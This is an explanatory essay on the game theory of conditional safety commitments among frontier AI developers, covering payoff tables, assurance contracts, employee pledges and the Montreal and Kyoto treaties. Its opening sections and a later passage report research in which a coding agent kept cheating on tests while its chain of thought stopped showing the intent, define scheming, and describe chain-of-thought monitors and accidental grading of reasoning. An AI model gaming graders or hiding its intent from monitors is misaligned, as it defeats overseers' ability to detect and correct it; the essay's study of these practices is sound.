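# Conditional commitments among AI developers to adopt costly safety practices if rivals do

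## Why a developer would make safety depend on its rivals

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something costly that takes effect only if a stated condition holds, either about what others do or about what the evidence shows. Governments have written such promises into arms-control treaties. An AI company might promise to train its models in a safer and more expensive way if enough of its rivals do the same. The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose best models are among the most capable in existence.

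A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers or acts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, automated graders score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer has to decide whether the graders may read the chain of thought or only the result. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI let the graders read it while training an agent on coding tasks. A little of this training made the agent more capable without making it cheat more. With more of it, the agent kept cheating, but its chain of thought stopped showing the intent. A developer that keeps its graders from reading the chain of thought therefore gives up a possible gain in capability so that it can still use the reasoning as evidence of the model's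 intent.

The evidence a developer most wants concerns scheming, which is an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend while it appears to comply. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from several competing companies, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) noted that the chain of thought often reveals when a model is feigning acceptable goals in the service of other ones. Leaving the chain of thought ungraded during training is therefore an anti-scheming training practice, meaning a training choice intended to make scheming less likely or easier to notice.

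The capability penalty is what a developer loses in performance, time or money by adopting a safety practice. Baker and colleagues called the version that arises here a "monitorability tax", meaning slightly weaker models or higher running costs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives an example of the higher costs. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power for each answer. It is less clear how large the penalty from blinding the graders would be for frontier models, because Baker and colleagues ran that experiment on a much less capable model.

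A developer that expects a somewhat weaker model and thinks the trade worth making still has to consider what its competitors will do. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, "all else equal", developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It also suggests that they might pass up a slight gain in capability to keep the reasoning legible. The "all else equal" condition fails if a rival lets its graders read everything, including the chain of thought, and ships the better product.

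### Two developers, two choices

The table shows the payoffs when developers A and B each either adopt the practice or decline it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and each includes everything the developer cares about, such as profit, market position and its own exposure to accidents.

| | B adopts | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
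| **A declines** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters. If both developers adopt, each gets R (reward), here 3. Both bear the penalty, but neither loses ground to the other and the models are safer. If neither adopts, each gets P (punishment), here 1, because their relative positions are the same but the models are more dangerous. If only one adopts, it gets S (the sucker's payoff), here 0, because it bears the penalty, loses customers and still faces the risks from its rival's less safe model. The rival gets T (temptation), here 5.

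If B adopts, A gets 5 by declining and 3 by adopting. If B declines, A gets 1 by declining and 0 by adopting. Declining is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both decline and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by adopting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever T > R > P > S. A does better by declining however likely it thinks B is to adopt. If A puts that probability at p, its expected payoff is 3p from adopting and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from declining. The difference is 1 + p, so A expects to gain more from declining the more confident it is that B will adopt.

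An unconditional promise to adopt would leave A with 0 if B didn't adopt. Promising "we adopt if you adopt" avoids that outcome, as long as A can see in time what B is doing. But once B has adopted, A would still be tempted to get 5 by not adopting, so it matters whether anything holds A to its word.

If T, the payoff for declining while the rival adopts, is 2 instead, A prefers to adopt when B adopts, because it gets 3 rather than 2. When B declines, A still prefers to decline. Mutual adoption and mutual refusal are then both stable, because neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each, but one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

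Here A's choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B adopting. Adopting is worth 3p and declining is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A adopts only if p is above one half. In general, p has to exceed (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)), so the threshold changes with the payoffs. If being the lone adopter were ruinous, with S at −2, A would need to be more than 75% sure that B would adopt. Two developers that both sincerely prefer the safe outcome can therefore keep declining because each doubts that the other will adopt.

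A literature review summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly distinguishes coordination problems, in which individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, in which they diverge. Agreement is easier in coordination problems. In an assurance game, believable information about the rival may be enough for developers to cooperate, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change.

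### Responsible development as a collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the general argument. A company sure of being first with a new kind of system would spend as much on safety as customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile. If it has competitors, and coming first is worth more than coming second, it has a reason to shift some of that money from safety to speed. Doing so improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut safety spending too. They end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. In the extreme case, they cut safety so far that winning is barely worth it.

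The paper describes this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each believes defecting is in its own interest. It adds that companies that cooperate on a level of safety can still compete on everything else.

They then identify five factors that favour cooperation. "High trust" means a higher probability that the rival will adopt. The other four are changes to the payoffs in the table: "shared upside" is a higher R, "low exposure" a higher S (less to lose from adopting alone), "low advantage" a lower T, and "shared downside" a lower P. The usual incentives for product safety change these same payoffs. Fines and liability lower T and P, while customers who pay extra for a safer product raise R and S.

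When T is 5, more trust does not help in a single round, as the arithmetic above showed. It helps only once the other payoffs change. Askell and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that real races run over many rounds. A developer that expects retaliation later gains less by cheating now, and one that expects reciprocity gains more by cooperating, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. They also concede that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, a concern that matters more in 2026 than it did in 2019.

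### What decides which game it is

Whether a developer would make its safety practices conditional on its rivals' depends mainly on the value of a lead and the share of the danger that falls on the careless developer itself.

A lead exists only when one developer adopts and the other does not, so its value affects only T and S in the table. If that value shrinks enough, T drops below R and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. Askell and colleagues note that firms entering a market late can do better than the pioneer by learning from its research and mistakes, and they present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Close competition makes the dilemma worse, since cutting safety work slightly may then be enough to change who is in front. A sudden jump in capability that put one company years ahead would also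 make it worse. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". He was writing about a speed limit agreed between countries. If the claim also holds between companies, T is closer to 2 than to 5 for small sacrifices, but may still be near 5 for large ones.

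The second quantity counts only the part of the harm from A's own model that falls on A, so even a terrible danger may not make A careful. Harm to bystanders affects A's payoff only if courts, regulators or customers penalize A for it, or if A cares about it. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, though they also benefit from reaching the market early, is that regulation, liability and the market penalize careless firms. They expect all of these to work less well for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, much of the harm would fall on third parties, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. Scheming fits this description closely, because it is covert by definition and its worst consequences would extend beyond the developer's customers.

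Whether the penalty for carelessness depends on the rival's choice matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose carelessness lowers a careless developer's payoff by 2.5, whatever its rival does. T falls to 2.5 and P to −1.5. Adopting is then better than declining whether the rival adopts (3 against 2.5) or declines (0 against −1.5), so the developer needs no promise from anyone. The assurance game arises when T falls and P largely does not. That could happen if customers punish a careless company mainly when they can switch to a careful one.

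Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the frontier developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma now. It reports on a petition signed in July 2026 by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, who say that no single lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The petition is good evidence that these employees think S is low, but S is 0 in both versions of the table, so a low S doesn't show which game the developers are in. That depends on what a company would do if it were certain that the others had stopped.

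An open letter in 2023 asked all labs to pause training for six months, and none did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to each lab's lack of confidence that the others would follow. Taken literally, this explanation describes an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a lab would keep training even if it were confident that the others would pause. Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down if others near the frontier verifiably did so likewise amounts to a claim that it prefers mutual restraint (R) to continuing while others hold back (T). But a company that privately preferred T would have every reason to say the same. Since such statements can't be used to determine which game the developers are in, an agreement should probably be designed to hold even in a prisoner's dilemma, which is the harder case.

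### Safety work that needs no condition

A good objection to this argument is that a lot of safety work pays for itself. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that buyers prefer products that work, accidents damage reputations, and lawsuits cost money.

OpenAI had a commercial reason for the monitoring in the opening case. During the training of a frontier model there, Baker and colleagues had a weaker model read the chains of thought and look for cheating on coding tasks. This monitor caught 95% of the instances of two widespread cheats, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs, and the team could repair the faulty training tasks. A coding assistant that passes its tests by skipping them is a bad product, so OpenAI also has some commercial reason to keep the reasoning legible.

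Other safety work takes little effort. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to the reward function during training. Redwood, an outside AI safety research group, guesses that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a fairly reliable check against such faults, but it labels this speculation. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts similar lapses that OpenAI found in its own training. Redwood's explanation for Anthropic's error is that the company's safety case did not rest much on the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority, though competition may also have contributed by causing haste. Making such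 a check conditional on rivals would be a mistake, since it would give a developer a reason to delay something it could do this month.

A practice also has to improve safety enough to make an agreement worthwhile; otherwise R is hardly above P. In its review of OpenAI's lapses, Redwood warns against focusing too much on keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought, because training on outputs alone can also affect the reasoning, and new models can pick up undesirable behavior from the older models whose outputs they learn from. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause of reduced monitorability. Korbak and colleagues worry that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could rule out methods that would make models safer by training their reasoning directly.

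This leaves a narrower class of practices for conditional commitments. These practices reduce the risk of scheming by a worthwhile amount, put the developer at a disadvantage even after any rewards from customers and courts, and give much of their benefit to people who are not paying for the model. Keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought belongs here to the extent that letting them see it produces a better model. A clearer case would be declining to use an architecture that reasons internally without writing its steps down. If that architecture turned out more capable or cheaper to run, buyers would notice the improvement immediately, but few would notice that its reasoning could no longer be read. A developer that turned it down alone would lose business to its rivals and receive the payoff of 0.

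## Matching pledges, assurance contracts and how they change the choice

A conditional pledge can protect a developer from having to adopt a costly practice alone. Suppose developers A and B can each sign one before deciding how to train their models. A developer that signs must adopt the practice if the other also signs, and will not adopt it otherwise. The payoffs then depend on who signs.

| | B signs | B refuses |
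|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A refuses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both sign, both adopt and each gets 3. If only one signs, its duty to adopt never begins, so both decline and each gets 1, the same as if neither signs. Unlike adopting in the prisoner's dilemma, signing therefore gains A 2 if B signs and loses it nothing if B refuses. If A thinks B will sign with probability q, A's expected payoff is 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, from signing and 1 from refusing.

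The pledge rules out the cases in which only one developer adopts, which removes the temptation payoff of 5 and the sucker's payoff of 0 from the table. The choice now depends only on whether R is greater than P. R is greater than P in the assurance game as well, so A and B don't need to know which of the two games they are in.

This works only if the promise is binding. A would still get 5 instead of 3 by breaking it, so a court, a regulator or a forfeited deposit would have to reduce A's payoff by more than 2.

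A must also be able to see whether B has adopted. Suppose A intends to keep its commitment but thinks B will secretly cheat with probability c. Signing with B is then worth 3(1 − c) to A, which is more than 1 only if c is below 2/3. If being the lone adopter is worth −2 rather than 0, c must be below 2/5.

The table also leaves out any third company. If C signs nothing and takes customers from A and B once they have adopted, their payoffs fall below 3. If each loses more than 2, they would do better to refuse.

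A must also really be prepared not to adopt the practice if B doesn't sign. If B expects A to adopt it anyway, B can refuse and get 5. If a developer is known for doing the safe thing regardless, its rivals may not take its condition seriously.

Even when all of this holds, mutual refusal remains stable because a developer gains nothing by signing alone. A small cost of signing, such as legal fees, can then deter a developer from signing. If signing costs 0.1, A signs only if 2q is more than 0.1, so q has to be above 5%. That is much lower than the 50% A needed in the assurance game to adopt without a condition, but a developer that is sure its rival will refuse still won't sign.

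### Promises that wait for each other

"I will if you will" can mean that developer A adopts a practice once B has adopted it, while B adopts it once A has. Each then waits for the other, so neither ever adopts, even though both have kept their promises. These promises are consistent with both developers adopting and with neither adopting, so something else has to determine which happens.

Better drafting can keep two companies from each waiting for the other to act first. Each company's duty should depend on whether its rival has signed, not on what the rival does, because a company can sign without waiting for anyone. Both duties should also start on the same date, so that neither company has to follow the practice alone. For example, A and B might agree that if both have signed by 1 March, each will follow the practice in all its training from 1 April. The agreement must cover training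 already under way on that date. Otherwise, B could start a six-month run on 31 March and avoid the duty until the autumn.

### Matching pledges

A matching pledge is a promise to do as much as a rival does, or a fixed share of it. *Understanding Collective Action* (Guttman, 1978) used matching to explain how people come to pay voluntarily for a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. In Guttman's procedure, each party first announces a matching rate, the amount it will add for each unit another party gives. Each then chooses a flat contribution, and the others match it at their announced rates.

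Suppose a unit of safety research costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two developers, A and B. Neither would buy a unit alone. If B promises to match each unit A buys with one of its own, A's payment of 1 produces two units, which are worth 1.2 to A. A would pay at any matching rate above two thirds. In Guttman's model, identical parties with perfect information provide the efficient amount without coercion.

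In *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, Guttman later tested the idea in the laboratory. One person's contributions tended to rise with another's, and the results fit the matching theory better than the conventional theory of how people fund public goods. Total contributions fell at first and then recovered.

Matching fails if each developer promises only to match the other and neither makes a flat contribution, because both then match zero. The efficient result also depends on the assumption that developers are identical, and real developers are far from identical.

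Guttman's procedure applies to quantities. Two developers could match each other's spending on safety research, or the share of computing power they devote to it, once they agreed whether a large company should match a small one in dollars or in percentages. But many anti-scheming training practices are all-or-nothing. A developer could keep its graders from reading the chain of thought in 60% of training, but if they read it in the other 40%, the model might still learn to hide its intent. For a practice like this, a matching pledge is the same as the yes-or-no pledge in the table. It also doesn't adjust for how much each company gives up, since the same rule may weaken one company's product slightly and another's a great deal.

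### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract extends the pledge to any number of parties. It binds those who sign only once a set number, the participation threshold, have signed. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A lower dike is useless. A resident who helps gets 900 if the others help too and loses 100 if they don't. A resident who stays home gets 950 if the others build the dike and 0 if they don't.

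Staying at home is better in both cases, because a resident who helps wastes the effort if the others stay at home, and can free-ride on their work if they build the dike. Suppose the mayor announces that work will begin only if enough people turn up to finish the job. Nobody can then waste any effort, so the loss of 100 becomes 0, but a free rider can still get 950. If the mayor instead requires everyone in town to agree, anyone who tries to free-ride also gets 0, because one refusal stops the work.

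Universal agreement is then stable, but so is universal refusal. Tabarrok points out that residents who expect their neighbours to stay away will stay away too. He also considers universal agreement fragile, because the town floods if a single resident refuses, even by mistake. A pledge that needs every frontier developer to join would be fragile in the same way, while a lower threshold would let some developers free-ride.

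Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their game, residents contribute whatever they like towards a streetlight and get their money back if the total falls short of the cost. Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two residents values it at 0.6. Both offering nothing is stable, because neither would pay the full cost alone. But neither has reason to offer more than 0.6, so each can work out that an offer below 0.4 can never succeed. An offer of at least 0.4 may get the light built, and they get the money back if the plan fails. Once both reason this way, their offers add up to exactly 1.

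Bagnoli and Lipman prove that any number of residents will build the light if it is worth more to them in total than it costs. The proof assumes that residents avoid any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse, and that their choices still make sense if others occasionally make mistakes. Refusing the pledge is such an option, since signing is never worse and sometimes better. On this reasoning, two developers that understand the table should both sign.

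The refund is essential because without it, the risk of a shortfall may put people off contributing. Nobody can refund a developer the capability it loses by training a weaker model, so the equivalent protection is that it should not have to change its training until enough others have signed.

The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. It also fails if the good can be provided in different amounts. In Bagnoli and Lipman's example, two residents each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Two lights are best, because the second adds 1.4 in value for an extra 1.3. But if the residents raise 2.3, at least one must be paying more than 1. That resident gains by taking back 1, because the remaining 1.3 still covers the first light and the second is worth only 0.7 to them.

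Their remedy is to collect money for one light at a time and stop as soon as a round falls short. An agreement between developers could likewise set a clear threshold or a series of separate steps. With a sliding scale, each signatory could do slightly less than it promised without ending the agreement.

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reviews earlier experiments on threshold rules. In the laboratory and in the field, people were willing to contribute more when a project needed a minimum total than when there was no minimum. But if the threshold is too high, the project can end up with nothing. The paper also describes a 1988 experiment by Banks and colleagues in which requiring unanimity seemed to lower contributions overall. A pledge that needs every developer's consent could have the same problem, although laboratory games are a rough guide to what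 companies would do.

### Paying signatories if the contract fails

Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract to counter self-fulfilling pessimism. An organiser promises to pay signatories a bonus if too few people sign. If enough sign, each pays a set price and the organiser provides the good. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), each signatory pays $80 for a good that is worth $100 to them. If the contract needs every signature, someone who signs gains $20 when the others sign and collects the bonus when they don't, while someone who refuses gets nothing.

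A sponsor could do the same for the developers in the pledge table by promising 0.5 to any developer that signs while its rival refuses. Signing alone would then be worth 1.5 rather than 1, so A would sign even if it were certain that B would refuse. The same is true for B, so both would sign and the sponsor would pay nothing.

Signing is the best choice regardless of what others do only if the contract requires everyone to sign. With a lower threshold, a person who expects enough others to sign would rather stay out and enjoy the good without contributing. Tabarrok shows that the contract can still succeed with exactly the required number of signatures, because none of those signatories can withdraw without losing the good. But any group of that size would work, so the parties still have to settle who will sign. This difficulty disappears if only signatories can use the good. A sponsor might,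 for example, give only developers who sign access to shared safety tools, but everyone would still benefit from the lower risk from safer models.

The scheme works less well if the organiser doesn't know how much the parties value the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the good costs nothing to produce. A profit-seeking organiser with many potential signatories would require about half of them to sign, and the contract would succeed only half the time. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that for much the same reason these contracts probably can't raise much money in realistic conditions.

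A sponsor of an AI pledge would face this problem too. There are only a few frontier developers, but each has reason not to reveal how much a practice would cost it. If B would lose by joining on any terms, A could sign just to collect the money, and the sponsor would have paid without changing how anyone trains their models.

Cason and Zubrickas tested contracts with refund bonuses experimentally in 2017 and, according to Cato Unbound, found that they increased the provision of public goods. *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers* summarises a paper that attributes the failure of most crowdfunding campaigns to the ordinary assurance contract, because people base their gifts on what they expect others to give and then fail to coordinate. The paper's proposed improvement also involves refunds.

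### Letting each party set its own condition

The drafter of an assurance contract sets one threshold for everyone, whereas the conditional contribution mechanism lets each party set its own. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a version in which each participant states how many people in total must contribute before they will too. The mechanism then selects the largest group whose members' conditions all hold.

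Suppose five developers take part. A, B and C will each adopt a practice if at least three developers, including themselves, adopt it. D will adopt it only if all five do, and E won't adopt it at all. A, B and C then adopt it, while D and E don't. If all five had instead said "only if all five do", each promise would have depended on the others, so both universal adoption and universal refusal would have been consistent with the promises. The rule would have settled the result by picking adoption.

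*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2019) describes a more general version in which each participant makes two offers, each promising a certain amount if the total reaches a certain level. For example, a developer could promise 5% of its computing power to safety research if the combined total reached one level, and 10% if it reached a higher one.

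The mechanism has many stable outcomes, including one in which nobody contributes. Reischmann (2015), in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, argues that people who play repeatedly will move away from the poor outcomes. Suppose four of five people are contributing, and one of them offers to contribute as long as at least three people do. Another member could then drop out, and that person would still contribute but be worse off than before. Offering to contribute only if at least four people do prevents this, and Reischmann calls such an offer unexploitable. He proves that if people make only unexploitable offers, and never switch to an offer that makes them immediately worse off, every lasting outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

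Reischmann tested the yes-or-no version at Heidelberg University with 195 participants, mostly students, in groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone had 10 points to keep or invest, and each investment paid 6 points to every member of the group. A person who invested therefore lost 4 points, but if everyone invested, they each got 30 points instead of the 10 they would have had if no one did. Members of some groups could make conditional offers, while members of the comparison groups could only choose whether to invest.

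At first, groups with and without conditional offers invested at similar rates. In the last ten rounds, members of groups with conditional offers invested 93% of the time, compared with 60% in the other groups. In another version, each person had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody knew which others would get nothing. Among those who did benefit, the rates were 81% with conditional offers and 53% without.

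In that second version, contributions in the groups with conditional offers collapsed at the end, more sharply than in the comparison groups. Reischmann thinks some members tried to free-ride on a working arrangement, which cancelled the other members' offers as well. The results also only partly supported his theory of how people reach agreement. Of the 20 groups with conditional offers, 14 settled on a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient, as he had predicted. But only about half of the offers were the safe kind that the theory assumes.

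Oechssler and colleagues tested the general version and found that almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when participants knew one another's valuations. People again contributed significantly more than in a comparison game without conditions. When they didn't know the valuations, contributions were still fairly high and did not decline over time.

Reischmann's experiment used groups of five, which is close to the size of a plausible agreement between frontier developers. But a computer invested the points as soon as an offer's conditions were met, so nobody could break a promise, and everyone could see what the others had done in earlier rounds. The results are good evidence that conditional offers help people cooperate when promises bind and compliance is visible. Developers would have to make promises binding and compliance visible themselves, and they are unlikely to get the 20 attempts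 that participants had.

### Proposals for AI companies and their employees

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' commitments, has proposed a conditional commitment for steps that would be costly and ineffective for one company to take alone. Under the proposal, each company would commit to take the step if assured that all other frontier developers will too, and would explain how it could get that assurance.

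The explanation matters because the proposal could otherwise become circular. Suppose companies A and B each publish this commitment. Each has promised to act only if it is assured that the other will, so neither commitment yet assures the other company of anything. To avoid this, each company could state that it will count an equivalent commitment from a rival as assurance, name a start date, and say what evidence would satisfy it that the rival was keeping its word. The proposal would then be an assurance contract that takes effect only if every frontier developer joins.

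*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, describes a pledge for employees rather than companies. An employee who signs agrees to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier developer also sign. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests first surveying researchers on which terms they would accept. Its initial list of developers is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research.

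Signatories would give their real names and prove where they work, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. Until then, a website would show how many people had signed at each company without identifying the companies. The secrecy protects people who sign when too few others do, much as a refund protects contributors in the streetlight game. The public count also lets people see when the threshold is near, which makes the pledge less likely to fail just because people expect it to.

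The threshold applies to each company separately. The proposal's example of a public count has 27 signatures at one company, 98 at another and 125 at a third. If the threshold, N, were 50, the first company's shortfall would block the pledge however many people signed at the others. Researchers at the Chinese companies may face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs, and an open question in the proposal is whether a version without them would be worthwhile.

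Nothing would bind the signatories either. Those who walked out could lose their jobs, and foreign researchers in the United States on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposal would also let people withdraw if their circumstances changed. Some might do so as the count approached the threshold and a walkout became likely, and others might stay on the list but keep working when the walkout began. The proposal's author has no reliable way to verify where people work without risk of alerting their employers.

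It is also uncertain how much a walkout would slow development. One commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that the time when a walkout could have a major effect may be ending.

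## How many developers must join, and what outsiders do

An agreement among more than two developers can take effect while some of them stay out. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that adopts a safety practice lowers the risk for all five, which is worth 1 to each of them. Adopting costs 2.5. If k developers adopt, each adopter gets k − 2.5 and each of the others gets k. If all five adopt, each gets 2.5. Without an agreement, nobody adopts and everyone gets 0, because adopting costs a developer 2.5 and brings it a benefit of only 1.

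An assurance contract can improve on this, but how much depends on its participation threshold. The table shows what happens if just enough developers sign to meet the threshold. An outsider is a developer that could compete with the signatories but hasn't signed.

| Threshold | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
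| 5 | 2.5 | (no outsiders) | 12.5 |

Suppose the threshold is three and A, B and C sign. None gains by leaving, because the agreement would end and the developer that left would see its payoff drop from 0.5 to 0. D doesn't gain by joining, because it gets 3 outside and would get 4 − 2.5, or 1.5, inside. If all five signed, each would get 2.5, but any of them could then leave and get 4. A second developer could follow, raising its payoff from 1.5 to 3. The departures would stop at three signatories. The developers would still have to decide which three sign, since each would rather be an outsider.

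Requiring everyone to sign ends free riding but gives each developer a veto, as with Tabarrok's dike. Suppose E's product would suffer badly, so that adopting costs E 6 instead of 2.5. E would lose 1 by signing, so it refuses. The other four then get 0, though they could have had 1.5 each by adopting without E. They could pay E to join, since the full agreement is worth 10 to the four together and E needs only a little more than 1. But E could hold out for much more, and a developer with ordinary costs could pretend to be in E's position. A single refusal does less damage when the threshold is three. If C drops out, D can gain 0.5 by taking its place.

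A threshold of five is also hard to believe. If E refuses, the other four can sign a new contract without it and get 1.5 each instead of 0. If E expects them to do that, it will refuse and collect 4. D can do the same with a threshold of four. A threshold of three is believable because, if one developer refused, the remaining two would each get −0.5 from a new contract and so would give up. A higher threshold therefore works only if the developers can convincingly rule out a second deal.

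### What signatories lose to outsiders

In the example, outsiders fail to reduce the risk but do no other harm. If they also take customers from the signatories, like the third company in the two-developer case, a small loss could cancel the benefit of joining at a threshold of three, because each signatory gains only 0.5. Investors may then move their money to the outsiders as well.

An online post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, argues that a company that paused its most advanced work could lose researchers to rivals that had not, and that their inside knowledge would speed up the rivals' work. The post suggests giving staff early warning, other projects or paid leave. A commenter adds that companies should pay them less in shares, which would lose value in a pause. The post's author claims no knowledge of how these companies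 run internally. The worry applies less to a change in training practice than to a pause, since researchers could keep building models.

The example also assumes that every adopter reduces the risk by the same amount. If most of the danger comes from the most capable model, the risk depends heavily on which developers stay out. An agreement that slowed three careful developers and let the least careful one take the lead could leave everyone less safe than no agreement would. This is more likely if the capability penalty is large, because a small one would rarely change which developer leads.

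### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no outside authority can make a country keep its word, so a treaty lasts only if its members don't want to leave. Barrett uses two models, one of which treats the treaty as a game that countries play repeatedly. In that model the agreement has to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the members must not prefer to forgive a defector when the time comes to punish it. Both models imply that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

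The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through a version of Barrett's analysis with ten identical countries that pollute a shared resource. If each acts alone, it cuts 40 units of pollution, and their combined welfare is 38,000. If all cooperate, each cuts 400 units, and combined welfare is 200,000. Signatories to a treaty choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so three signatories cut 120 units each. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty has only three members. Combined welfare is then 57,200, and the treaty achieves about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

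Members do more when another country joins and less when one leaves, which gives countries some reason to join. In this version, that isn't enough to persuade a fourth country, however many countries there are. In other versions, anywhere from none to all of the countries sign, but when there are many countries, nearly all of them sign only if cooperation would gain them very little.

This is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because three frontier developers could make up most of the frontier. But the model's assumption that all parties are identical fits AI developers badly. A developer with more to lose from an accident might join even when the model predicts that it would stay out.

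The parties usually choose the threshold themselves. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model this in three stages. Countries first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. The result is a treaty that some countries never join, even though they agreed to its threshold.

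The five-developer example helps explain why. A developer that is sure it will stay outside gets 0 if there is no agreement, 3 with a threshold of three and 4 with a threshold of four. It therefore has reason to support a threshold of four and oppose one of five, which would give it 2.5. A developer that doesn't know whether it will be outside would choose five, because its average payoff would be 2.5, compared with 2 for a threshold of four and 1.5 for a threshold of three. Developers may therefore find it easier to agree on a high threshold early, before any of them is sure it will stay outside.

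### Montreal and Kyoto

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have a participation threshold, but that little is known about whether thresholds help countries cooperate. The two best-known treaties with thresholds had very different outcomes.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under *Article 16*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and they accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals. Neither eleven small countries nor a handful of large ones could bring it into force alone. The treaty took effect on the planned date.

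Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its restrictions on trade with outsiders. Parties may not trade the chemicals it controls, or products containing them, with countries that haven't joined, so a country that stayed out would have lost those markets. The threat was believable because the ban also protected parties from losing production to outsiders. They never had to carry it out. The protocol also limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a party can't evade its limit by buying abroad. Poorer countries received easier limits at first, along with help with their costs that had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007.

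Conditions for an agreement to protect the ozone layer were unusually favourable. Barrett points out that ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. A frontier developer that gives up a more capable training method may have no such replacement to sell.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a target for industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average. It would take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%. After the United States pulled out, the remaining countries could reach 55% only if Russia ratified, which gave Russia a veto.

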